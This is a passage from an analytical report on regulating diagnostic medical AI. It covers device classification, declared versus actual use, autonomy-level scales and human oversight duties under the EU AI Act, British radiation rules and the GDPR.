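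The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, takes a softer line in MDCG 2019-11, its guidance on software. The group revised this guidance in June 2025, mostly with clarifications and further examples. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers and assessors rely on it. It combines the patient's situation with the role of the output:

| Patient's situation | Output serves to diagnose or treat | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
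|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Not serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

Software that draws a dermatologist's attention to a suspicious mole would probably count as driving clinical management, and software that decides a patient can go home would probably count as diagnosing. If an assessor considers a possible melanoma critical, changing from the first role to the second moves the software from Class IIb to Class III. DERM's European certificate for autonomous use is in Class III. When the situation isn't serious, both roles fall in the same class.

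Lowering the class further because a clinician reviews the output would let a manufacturer avoid scrutiny by adding a required signature to the instructions. Review does give someone a chance to catch the software's mistakes, but even genuine review is an uncertain safeguard. The radiologists in the Nottingham experiment examined every mammogram and still missed most of the cancers that the program had missed.

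Under British rules, which derive from an older EU directive, a device's class depends partly on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), defines this term broadly in its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. A device can qualify if it makes a diagnosis independently, if it provides decisive information for one, or if its manufacturer claims that it performs or supports a clinician's diagnostic tasks. An aid can meet this definition as easily as an autonomous product, which may be why DERM needed only its existing Class IIa mark when British hospitals dropped the second read.

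### Declared purpose and actual influence

All these rules start from the purpose the manufacturer declares, but lawyers can disagree about whether anything else should count. On a formalist reading, the declared purpose alone determines what a product is and which requirements apply to it. On a functional reading, the product's foreseeable influence on decisions also counts. The two readings give different results when a manufacturer labels a program as an aid but could easily predict that busy clinics will rely on it alone.

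Formalists argue that a manufacturer can choose its claims and its design but can't supervise every reading room. A regulator also needs a stated use to judge the evidence, because software's sensitivity and safety can differ from one use to another. And if a manufacturer became responsible for an unapproved use merely by learning of it, it would have a reason not to find out what its customers do.

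In *Brain Products* (2012), Europe's highest court took a largely formalist view of what counts as a medical device. A competitor wanted equipment that recorded electrical activity in the brain treated as a medical device because doctors could use it for diagnosis. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

The case for classifying devices by function starts with the incentive that relying on labels creates. A modest label can bring a lower class and easier evidence requirements, even when the product's design encourages customers to use it beyond the label. A warning also does little to change how a tired clinician treats a result that is nearly always right. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, write that a system's classification under the Act depends partly on its clinical role, autonomy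 and setting, as well as its intended purpose. They note that the same underlying model may face only transparency rules when it does administrative work, but become regulated device software when it gives advice about a particular patient.

Participants in the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop on 5 February 2026 also leaned towards the functional reading. They thought that regulation should depend on a product's actual functions and risks, and that a stated intent or a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" shouldn't exempt a product that in fact provides diagnoses. The AI Airlock is a programme in which the agency tests its rules on real products with companies, clinicians and patients. The workshop dealt only with products based on language models, and its findings aren't MHRA policy.

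The delegates found the functional test hard to apply consistently. They thought a chatbot that says "You have this disease" would probably be a medical device, but they didn't think the same of one that says "You may have this disease", because that wording leaves the decision to the user. A frightened patient might well react the same way to both. A functional test that depends on a verb can be manipulated in the same way as a label.

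American law combines the two readings. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) describe the types of evidence that can establish an intended use. A product doesn't acquire a new intended use solely because the company knows that doctors use it in an unapproved way. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market* (2022), that knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, such as promotional claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The foundation wants the FDA to use this power sparingly. Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) notes that the agency also kept an older provision. It allows the circumstances in which a product is used with the company's knowledge to help establish intent, even if no label or advertisement mentions that use.

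EU law defines a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's own materials, including the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation, and classifies the device accordingly. But the manufacturer must also control the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This division seems sensible, because the declared purpose is a workable basis for choosing a class and the evidence to go with it, while foreseeable use is a better guide to what could go wrong. A manufacturer that knows clinics are tempted to skip the reading when its device reports a "normal" result should have to address that risk, even if its label forbids the practice.

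### A hospital that stops reviewing

Suppose a hospital buys chest X-ray software labelled as an aid to radiologists. For a year, radiologists read every image. Then two of them leave, and the hospital begins sending out reports for the X-rays the software classifies as normal without a radiologist reading the images. The software's code, threshold and label stay the same.

The hospital used to review all reports on X-rays that the software labels normal, but now reviews none of them. The software's intended purpose is what the manufacturer declared, and that has not changed, so the hospital is now using the software outside its label.

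The legal consequences are less clear. The MHRA report recognises that increased autonomy may amount to a change in intended purpose, which can require reclassification and a new assessment. But that passage is about updates and new functions, for which the manufacturer is responsible. Under the EU's device regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A formalist could argue that a hospital doesn't change the intended purpose by altering a rota, since it has published no new claim. On the functional reading, the hospital has in effect created an autonomous product. The EU AI Act places duties on deployers under either reading.

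In the United States, the FDA generally lets doctors decide how to use a legally marketed device on their patients. A hospital-wide rule that no doctor will look at certain images does not fit easily with that freedom. In a February 2026 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR) made a related complaint that intended-use statements sometimes fail to distinguish clinicians who interpret images from staff who only handle the software (ACR, 2026). This ambiguity can lead to uses that go beyond what the FDA would regard as the practice of medicine and that change the device's risks.

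The manufacturer may share the responsibility. If its sales staff suggested the new arrangement, or if it added a button that releases normal reports automatically, the FDA could treat this as evidence of a new intended use. If the company noticed the change in its data, that knowledge alone wouldn't be enough to establish a new intended use.

The company might not notice the change. If it hosts the viewing software, it could see that nobody opens the normal images any more, or that corrections have fallen to zero. But many programs send their results to the hospital's archive, so the company receives the same stream of images before and after the change.

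The FDA would be even less likely to find out, because MAUDE, its public database of device problems, relies on complaints. The ACR considers MAUDE inadequate for radiology software because radiologists who disagree with a program rarely interrupt their work to report it and just write the correct finding in the report. In the example, such disagreements no longer occur.

Patients and their doctors would see the consequences without recognising the cause. If the software labels 12,000 X-rays a year as normal and one in 400 shows something significant, as Storey and colleagues found for another program, 30 patients a year would wrongly get a normal report. These patients would return months apart, to different doctors, with different diseases. Each doctor might reasonably assume that a radiologist had missed something, as radiologists sometimes do.

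The remaining radiologists, whose worklists have suddenly become shorter, are best placed to notice when a device is used outside its intended purpose. Delegates at the MHRA workshop similarly proposed that the health system and outside clinicians act as "smoke detectors" for products that drift beyond their purpose, and recommended a way to report such use. The proposal depends on staff knowing what the label permits and being willing to report their own employer.

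The delegates also wanted manufacturers to build technical safeguards against use outside the label, because they considered disclaimers too weak. In this example, the software could hold back a normal report until someone had opened the image, which would at least stop a hospital from dropping review by an administrative decision. They also noted that strong restrictions may make a product less attractive and drive users towards tools without them. The delegates were thinking mainly of patients who turn to general-purpose chatbots, but a short-staffed hospital could make a similar choice between two suppliers.

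The change is even harder to detect when nobody decides to make it. Radiologists might spend 30 seconds on each normal X-ray in January, 12 in June and three in December. Their review would have become nominal at some point during the year, but there would be no new policy, software version or date to report.

### The radiology societies since 2020

American radiologists' best-known objection to autonomous imaging AI was about what the FDA should authorise. At an FDA workshop in February 2020, several researchers and developers proposed ways to authorise such software. The chairs of the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) responded with a joint letter, which RAPS (2020) reported on 2 July. They doubted that the FDA could provide reasonable assurance that autonomous AI was safe and effective without more rigorous testing and surveillance.

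AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* quotes the two organizations' conclusion that "autonomously functioning AI algorithms should not be implemented at this time". They wanted such software to match the physicians it would replace, including in using clinical context and noticing secondary findings. That standard is demanding for a program with a narrow task, such as clearing normal X-rays, because the program can pass everything unusual to a person. But the objection is reasonable for the X-rays it does clear, because nobody would consider those patients' histories.

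Both organisations had asked the FDA to wait, but they have since softened part of that position. In 2024 they joined the five-society statement by Brady and colleagues, which offers methods for judging whether a tool is suitable for possible autonomous function (Imaging Technology News, 2024). These methods describe what a hospital or regulator should check.

Radiology societies have continued to defend FDA review of assistive software. ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) reports that they opposed a government proposal that year to exempt several types of imaging software from premarket notification. The issue returned in October 2025, when a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt new CADe, CADx and CADt products if their manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar device.

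RSNA (2026) opposed the petition outright. It warned that radiology AI can fail silently, with failures appearing as missed findings and delayed diagnoses, and that a system's behaviour may vary with patterns of use even when nobody updates the software. The ACR didn't reject the idea in principle but asked for many additional safeguards. It strongly supported the petition's condition that primary users be able to interpret the images without the device.

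The ACR added that if the FDA requires qualified users, the agency could perhaps stop requiring evidence that a device improves their reading and rely on tests of the software alone. This puts a lot of trust in qualifications. In the experiments on automation bias, some qualified readers did worse with a program than without it, which tests of the software alone would not reveal.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused the requested 510(k) exemption for radiology AI devices. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and limits on monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis devices as interchangeable. Their intended uses differ, so experience with one may not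 prepare a manufacturer for the other.

Neither society's 2026 letter discusses autonomous AI, and neither seems to have withdrawn the 2020 objection. Meanwhile, the ACR's council approved an AI standard for imaging departments in 2026, described in ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. On 1 December, the college announced an accreditation programme based on the standard, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will assess how a facility selects, tests and monitors its software and trains its staff, and each facility will keep an inventory of the AI it uses. An assessor at the hospital in the example could compare that inventory with the radiologists' worklists and find the X-rays that nobody reads.

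## Autonomy levels as claims about products

An accreditation assessor who found "level 4" in a hospital's AI inventory would not know whether anybody reads the images, because the number means different things on different scales. On the five-level scale that Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed for medical AI in 2020, level 4 is "high automation", one step below the top. On the scale proposed in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021), level 4 is the top, where the AI makes decisions and no human backup is available. The AMA's scale for autonomous software has no level 4, since its highest level is III.

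A single product can therefore be placed at very different levels. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* puts IDx-DR at the most advanced level, "full automation". For Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, full automation means working in any medical setting. IDx-DR looks for one disease in adults with diabetes, so level 4 would fit better. The AMA's definitions would probably put it at Level I, the lowest of the autonomous levels, because a physician has to act on its recommendation. The levels differ, even though nobody disputes what IDx-DR does, because one scale may describe what a program returns, another what its manufacturer intends, and another what people do with the result.

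### One program at three sites

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak base their levels on who monitors and responds to medical events, who is available as a backup decision-maker, and how narrow the program's medical domain and patient population are. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Under conditional automation, a clinician acts as the backup.

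David Lyell and colleagues published a three-level scale in 2021, which Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* explains with examples. An assistive device does something that the clinician also does, such as marking possible cancers on a mammogram, and the clinician makes the decision. A device provides "autonomous information" if it gives the clinician something separate to use, such as a heart rhythm measurement. A device provides an "autonomous decision" if someone can act on its result directly, as family doctors do with IDx-DR.

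The AMA calls software assistive if it provides relevant data, augmentative if it derives a score or category, and autonomous if it reaches its own interpretation. At autonomous Level I, a physician has to accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the physician has a chance to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

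Suppose a program returns one of two results for each chest X-ray, "normal, no follow-up needed" or "abnormal, CT scan recommended". Its label says that a radiologist makes the final decision. Three sites use it:

- At a city hospital, a radiologist reads every X-ray with the result in view and writes the report.
- A short-staffed hospital acts on each result after an hour unless the duty radiologist, who receives an alert, stops it.
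- A remote clinic has no radiologist. Its family doctor, who can't reliably interpret chest X-rays, accepts or rejects each recommendation.

| Scale | City hospital | Short-staffed hospital | Remote clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Level 2, decision support | Level 3, conditional automation | Level 4, high automation |
| AMA, 2025 wording | Assistive or augmentative | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, Level I |
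| AMA, wording from 2027 | Autonomous, Level I | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, Level I |
| Lyell, judged by the label | Assistive | Assistive | Assistive |
| Lyell, judged by what the site does | Assistive | Autonomous decision | Autonomous decision |
| Unreviewed share | 0% | Up to 100%, depending on how many images the radiologist opens in time | 100% |

The criteria that concern the program give one answer for all three sites. It returns the same kind of output everywhere, looks for the same diseases and has the same label. The criteria that concern people give different answers. A radiologist decides at the city hospital, a radiologist can step in at the short-staffed one, and nobody at the remote clinic can check the result. (Anyone who counted the family doctor as a backup would put the clinic at level 3.)

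*Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a Harvard summary of the scale by Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, refers to the extent to which AI "is intended to be deployed autonomously". A manufacturer could therefore choose a level before selling the program, but it would be predicting monitoring and backup that depend on the customer's staff.

### The AMA's change of wording

The AMA's classification has moved closer to the product. *Appendix S* (2025) based the classification on "the clinical procedure or service provided to the patient" and on the work the machine does for the physician. Software counted as autonomous only if the service did not require a physician's interpretation and report. At the city hospital, the patient receives a radiologist's interpretation, so the program's part in that service would be assistive or augmentative. The retinal billing codes likewise depend on who or what reads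 the photograph.

The May 2026 wording, which takes effect in January 2027 according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026), classifies software by its outputs and their role in clinical care. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* describes the scheme as output-based from the beginning and reports that "software output(s)" has replaced "machine" throughout. Read literally, the new definitions make the program autonomous at all three sites. But the word "role" leaves some room for the workflow, and the panel might decide that a program is only augmentative if a radiologist checks every result.

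They also put the city hospital and the remote clinic at the same level, although the unreviewed share is zero at the hospital and 100% at the clinic. Level I requires a physician's judgement but doesn't require the physician to examine the image. This may not matter much for billing, but it could badly mislead a clinic that used the level to decide how much supervision the program needs.

### Which decision the level describes

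Scales can also give similar software different levels because they classify different decisions. Festor and colleagues put FDA-approved software that detects strokes on brain scans and alerts physicians at level 1, the lowest level that involves any AI. Lyell and colleagues put such triage software in their highest category, autonomous decisions. Both ratings are reasonable, since the first fits the diagnosis and the second fits the choice of who looks at the scan early. A level assigned to "the system" doesn't specify which of these decisions it describes.

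Festor and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that one can assess a system's autonomy only in relation to its environment and tasks. An autonomy level that met this condition would come with a description of both.

### The driving levels

Numbered levels are familiar from cars. The engineering association SAE defines six in its standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 2 the driver supervises the system continuously. At Level 3 the driver may stop supervising but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for example by stopping the car safely, but works only under certain conditions.

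SAE assigns these levels to features, such as automated parking or motorway driving, rather than to cars, and the level at any moment depends on which feature the driver has switched on. Vara's mammography software, with its three modes, is similar.

The full standard, SAE (2021), states that a level expresses the manufacturer's design intent and that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Under the standard, a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over. A feature designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it throughout. By this rule, a version of DERM designed to discharge patients on its own would have had the same level before and after an English hospital dropped the second read.

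This works fairly well for cars because the design largely determines what the human has to do. The feature does the steering and braking. SAE says that manufacturers design Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their operating limits and to prevent use outside them. A driver can misuse a lane-keeping system, but can't turn it into a robotaxi by changing who supervises it.

The analogy with driving automation wrongly assumes that the manufacturer's design fixes the human's role. A hospital can change that role by sending the diagnostic software's results to someone else. SAE's scale also excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn a driver, because they neither drive nor change what the driver has to do. Most diagnostic software likewise only supplies information.

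The car's fallback doesn't transfer well to diagnostic AI either. A Level 4 car that can't continue can pull over, and its passengers are then reasonably safe. A program that can't analyse an X-ray has no equivalent, so the clinic has to provide the fallback.

The analogy works better for treatment devices that act on the patient directly. In an artificial pancreas, software repeatedly reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the insulin dose, so its output directly changes the patient's treatment. The design of such a device determines much more of what happens next than the design of a program that reads X-rays does.

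Even for cars, SAE says an accurate description of a Level 1 to 4 feature has to give both its level and its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. SAE calls the combination a usage specification. It also warns that a higher level is not a better one, and it avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it for everything from driver assistance to full automation.

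### Assigning levels from documents

Researchers usually have to rely on documents to judge how autonomous medical AI is. Lyell and colleagues used the FDA's approval documents to classify 49 devices: 23 as assistive, 12 as providing autonomous information and 14 as providing autonomous decisions. Two researchers assigned the levels separately and agreed almost perfectly, so the documents must be fairly clear about what clinicians are supposed to do. But Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may use the devices differently in practice.

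Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 8,532 trials of medical AI from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The AI model Claude assigned each trial to one of four levels, using the text of its registry entry:

- At Level 1 the software runs silently and has no influence on care.
- At Level 2 it gives advice, and clinicians keep full authority over decisions.
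- At Level 3 it is part of the workflow, for example through automatic prioritisation or alerts.
- At Level 4 it changes a treatment, such as an infusion rate, without mandatory human review of each change.

Rokach divided Level 2 trials into groups A1 and A2. In A1, the protocol required a clinician to judge every recommendation, and in A2, the output triggered a clinical action without mandatory review. Rokach classified the workflow of each trial, not the product, so the same program could be at Level 1 in a silent trial, in A1 where a radiologist must check its output, and in A2 where no review is required.

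A registry entry that doesn't mention human review is hard to classify. Researchers may leave out the review because radiologists at their hospital read every image anyway. The classifier will overstate autonomy if it treats the omission as a lack of review, and may understate it if it defaults to ordinary practice. Such gaps are common in published studies too. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, could assign a level to only 24 of its 43 studies.

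Rokach's results depend heavily on the coding rule. The analysis found 184 trials at Level 4, but a separate label for each trial's stage of development marked only six as semi-autonomous. Rokach attributes the discrepancy to inconsistent wording in the source data and considers 184 the better estimate. That may be right, but two labels for much the same thing gave counts that differ thirtyfold, which is a reason for caution about both.

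The levels also don't follow the amount of human review. A program that clears mammograms without a radiologist could not reach Level 4, because it doesn't adjust a treatment. It might be in A2, part of Level 2, even though nobody reviews the exams it clears. A triage program would be at Level 3 even if radiologists read every image. Of the 184 trials at Level 4, 125 concern glucose control in diabetes, and Rokach concludes that AI in nearly all other medical settings has not yet reached the autonomy of these closed-loop systems. This is true of software that controls treatment, but it doesn't show that diagnostic software rarely acts without a clinician.

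### The case for keeping levels

Autonomy levels are short enough to compare quickly. A hospital manager comparing 30 products can read a column of numbers but probably won't read 30 workflow descriptions. Researchers need categories for the same reason, and Rokach could hardly have compared thousands of trials without them.

Payment is probably the best reason to keep autonomy levels. An insurer can't negotiate a separate price for every hospital's rota, so it needs a limited number of services with stable names. The AMA had one code classified as AI in 2021 and has since accepted 43, for code years up to 2028. Frank and colleagues add that software can increase a physician's work, because somebody has to interpret its output, which may be complex. They want codes to show how much of a service the software performs and how much the physician does, so that payment reflects both.

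Levels could also be tied to workflows from the start. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* proposes levels for AI agents based on what people have to approve. At level A1, the agent writes drafts that nobody may use without explicit human approval. This is clearer than "partially autonomous", and a hospital can check whether the approval step exists. But the level then describes a particular installation, so a manufacturer can't promise it. A nominal review would also still satisfy the definition.

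### The case for a workflow statement

A single level can't represent a clinic that handles some cases differently from others. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* addresses this by classifying each function of a system separately and, where the criteria point to several levels, choosing the highest level of delegated authority. This rule is cautious, but if it were applied to a whole clinic, it would give the same level to a clinic that leaves 1% of its cases unreviewed and one that leaves 99% unreviewed.

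Autonomy levels also influence who gets the blame. *When Doctors and AI Interact* describes the reasoning that responsibility shifts from the doctor to the system's designers as automation increases, and argues that this reasoning needs critical analysis. It can go badly wrong if the level comes from the product's label. The program at the remote clinic is labeled "assistive," so the family doctor would appear responsible for results that he or she cannot check.

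The alternative is a short statement of what happens at a particular site. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, define autonomy as an ability of the humans, AI and robot together. They also want records to make explicit who started a task, who stepped in and who remained accountable. For diagnostic software, five entries would cover most of what matters. This is an example for an invented hospital that lets software report some chest X-rays:

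| Entry | Workflow statement, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Sending a normal report on an adult's chest X-ray |
| Unreviewed share | 95% of X-rays that the software labels clearly normal and 0% of the rest, or 7,600 of 20,000 overall (38%) |
| Recipient | The family doctor who requested the X-ray, who doesn't examine the image |
| Deferral rule | Before any report goes out, a radiologist reads every X-ray that the software can't process or doesn't label clearly normal, and a random 5% of those it does |
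| Fallback | If the software fails, every X-ray stays in the radiologists' queue |

The scale by Bitterman, Aerts and Mak would put this hospital at level 4 for the X-rays that go out unread and at level 2 for the others. If the hospital changed the threshold so that the software cleared twice as many X-rays, both levels would stay the same, but the share of all X-rays that go unreviewed would rise from 38% to 76%. The levels would also stay the same if the hospital sent the reports to patients instead of family doctors, although a patient is less likely to notice that a normal report doesn't fit the symptoms.

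Someone has to keep the statement up to date, and a hospital with 20 programs may need more than 20 statements, since one program can settle several decisions. The statement doesn't cover accuracy, so it should name the software version and the threshold and cite the evidence for them. It can also be wrong, for example if the hospital counts nominal reviews as real ones.

A manufacturer couldn't complete the statement before a sale, but it could state limits, such as AutoPap's cap on unreviewed slides. Insurers could keep using the AMA's categories for payment, since they mainly need to know which service they are paying for.

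An accreditation assessor could check most of the statement in an afternoon. The viewing software's logs would show whether a radiologist had opened the X-rays outside the clearly normal group before the reports on them went out. To test the fallback, the assessor could ask the hospital to disconnect the AI for an hour and see where new X-rays go.

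## Human oversight rules and who must meet them

Rules on human oversight apply to four things: the product, the organisation that uses it, the professional act of interpreting a test, and the decision about the patient. So if an accreditation assessor finds that nobody reads some of a hospital's X-rays, the hospital may or may not be breaking the law.

| What the rule binds | Example | Who has to comply | What it requires |
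|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The manufacturer | A design that allows people to oversee the software |
| The deploying organisation | Article 26 of the EU AI Act | The hospital, clinic or screening programme | Competent overseers, monitoring, and use according to the instructions |
| The professional act | IR(ME)R, the British rules on medical radiation | The employer and the staff who evaluate images | A trained person responsible for evaluating each X-ray |
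| The decision about the patient | Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Whoever controls the patient's data, usually the hospital | Limits on significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing |

A deployment can satisfy one of these rules and breach another. Suppose a hospital buys software certified to report normal chest X-rays without a human reader, follows the instructions and monitors the results. In an EU country, this would probably satisfy Articles 14 and 26. In England, the same deployment would breach IR(ME)R each time nobody evaluated an X-ray.

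### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside assessor must review before sale. Most diagnostic imaging software is in this group.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

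- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the product could withhold a normal report until someone opens the image, or the provider could instruct the hospital to reread a random sample of cleared images.

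Article 14's requirement on automation bias is modest. It doesn't explicitly require the provider to show that clinicians catch the software's errors, and a radiologist who is well aware of the bias can still overlook a finding that the software missed.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It otherwise remains free to organise its own staff.

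These duties only partly overlap with the five conditions for a real review. Article 26 covers competence and authority, and the "support" it requires might include enough time. But it doesn't explicitly require the overseer to see the patient's data, or to do so before anyone acts on the result.

Compliance therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions. The hospital that stopped reading normal X-rays after two radiologists left would breach Article 26 if the instructions required a radiologist to read every image, and nobody would need to settle whether the hospital had become a manufacturer. If the instructions said only that "a radiologist remains responsible", the hospital could argue that it had complied. An instruction such as "a radiologist opens every image before the report goes out" would be much easier to enforce.

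Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. A programme that had deleted its logs by then might not know which software version or threshold it had used to clear a woman's exam. Khan and Saeed propose that the logs record clinicians' overrides as well as model versions and outputs, which would help a hospital see whether its reviewers ever overrule the system.

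Patients get little from these provisions. Article 26's duty to tell people about the use of AI applies only to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency dispatch, so it doesn't cover ordinary diagnostic devices. Van Kolfschooten points out that the Act's right to an explanation also excludes medical devices. Neither provision would require a screening programme to tell a woman that no radiologist had looked at her mammogram.

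### What changed in July 2026

Neither article binds the makers or users of diagnostic devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
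| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where the law on a particular product already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. This could reduce the manufacturer's oversight duties without changing the hospital's.

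The Act exempts devices on the market before 2 August 2028 unless their design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, though it is uncertain whether every public hospital counts as one.) This exemption suits diagnostic software badly. A private clinic could make its use of an older program autonomous in 2029 by no longer reading normal X-rays, without any change to the program's design. A new model, however, might well count as a significant change even if radiologists still read every image. Vara replaced its models three times during PRAIM, so actively developed products may not keep the exemption for long.

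Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July, they have only had to take measures that support this understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent, but hospitals won't have to meet it for diagnostic devices until 2028.

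In December 2025, the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The July regulation did this for machinery but not for medical devices. The proposal is part of a wider reform of device law, on which the European Parliament's health committee has now adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on 3 December 2026, the day of the committee's vote, that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of these companies earn money from such checks.

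If devices did leave the Act, the hospital's duties might be harder to replace than the manufacturer's. For products in this position, the European Union expects other laws to take over requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. For machinery, it expects them to take over a few more provisions, but in neither case does it include Article 26, which covers the hospital's duties. Unless device law or national law imposed the same duty, a hospital would not have to put a competent person in charge of overseeing its diagnostic software.

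### Whether monitoring a site counts as oversight

Vara presents ATMON, which monitors screening sites instead of individual exams, as the human oversight that the AI Act will require. The Act gives this reading some support. Under Article 14, oversight should match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every output of every system. The article requires individual checks in one case: at least two competent people must separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Legislators evidently knew how to require case-by-case verification but did not require it for medical devices.

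The phrase "in any particular situation" counts against reading Article 14 as satisfied by someone who sees only a site's weekly totals, because that person can't decide to reverse the result for a particular woman. Even if Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, a radiologist who could open a woman's exam when her doctor called with a concern would rarely catch a missed cancer, because most women with one have no symptoms at first and nobody would call.

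Under Article 14, human oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. Monitoring a site can reveal that the software has deteriorated, but it does not address the cancers that the software misses when it works as expected.

On the most plausible reading, site monitoring can form a large part of the oversight but not all of it. The clinic would also need a way to retrieve and reverse individual results, and someone of its own with the authority to stop the software. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for assigning the overseers but doesn't say they must be the deployer's employees, so a clinic might try to assign the supplier's staff. The supplier would then be overseeing its own product, and the clinic would still have its own duties to monitor the system and suspend it if necessary. The Commission has to publish guidelines on how to apply both articles, which may settle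 the question before 2028.

### When a score is the decision

The GDPR already applies to diagnostic software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. Either the patient must have given explicit consent, or a law must allow the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the patient's rights need suitable safeguards.

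A screening programme that sends all-clear letters on the software's output alone makes decisions without human involvement. For a woman with cancer, such a letter can delay treatment by two years. The programme's operators could argue that an all-clear doesn't significantly affect a healthy woman, who would have received the same letter from a radiologist, but nobody knows in advance which women have cancer. Van Kolfschooten notes that automated decisions in healthcare, unlike those in credit scoring, can directly affect a patient's body, health and life. This makes it hard to argue that they are less significant than a refused loan.

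The most important ruling on Article 22 arose from a refused loan. The woman who had applied for it asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about the score it had calculated for how likely she was to repay her debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the agency could have denied making any decision and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

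The family doctor who receives a result from retinal software is in much the same position as the lender. The doctor formally decides whether to refer the patient, but has no independent way to check the result and almost always follows it. If the ruling carries over to medicine, the software's result probably counts as the decision, even though a doctor acts on it.

The ruling is harder to apply to a radiologist who reads the image with the software's result in view. A better test of whether the radiologist drew strongly on the result than agreement between the two is whether the radiologist would have decided differently if the software had returned the opposite result for the same image. Agreement is weak evidence because both may be right. The family doctor would nearly always have decided differently. A radiologist who commits to a reading before seeing the result seldom would. The experiments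 on over-reliance suggest that a radiologist who sees the result before the image sometimes would, and that this is more common among less experienced readers. The court didn't say how often a person must follow a score before it becomes the decision, and a test designed for lenders gives little guidance on where to draw the line for doctors.

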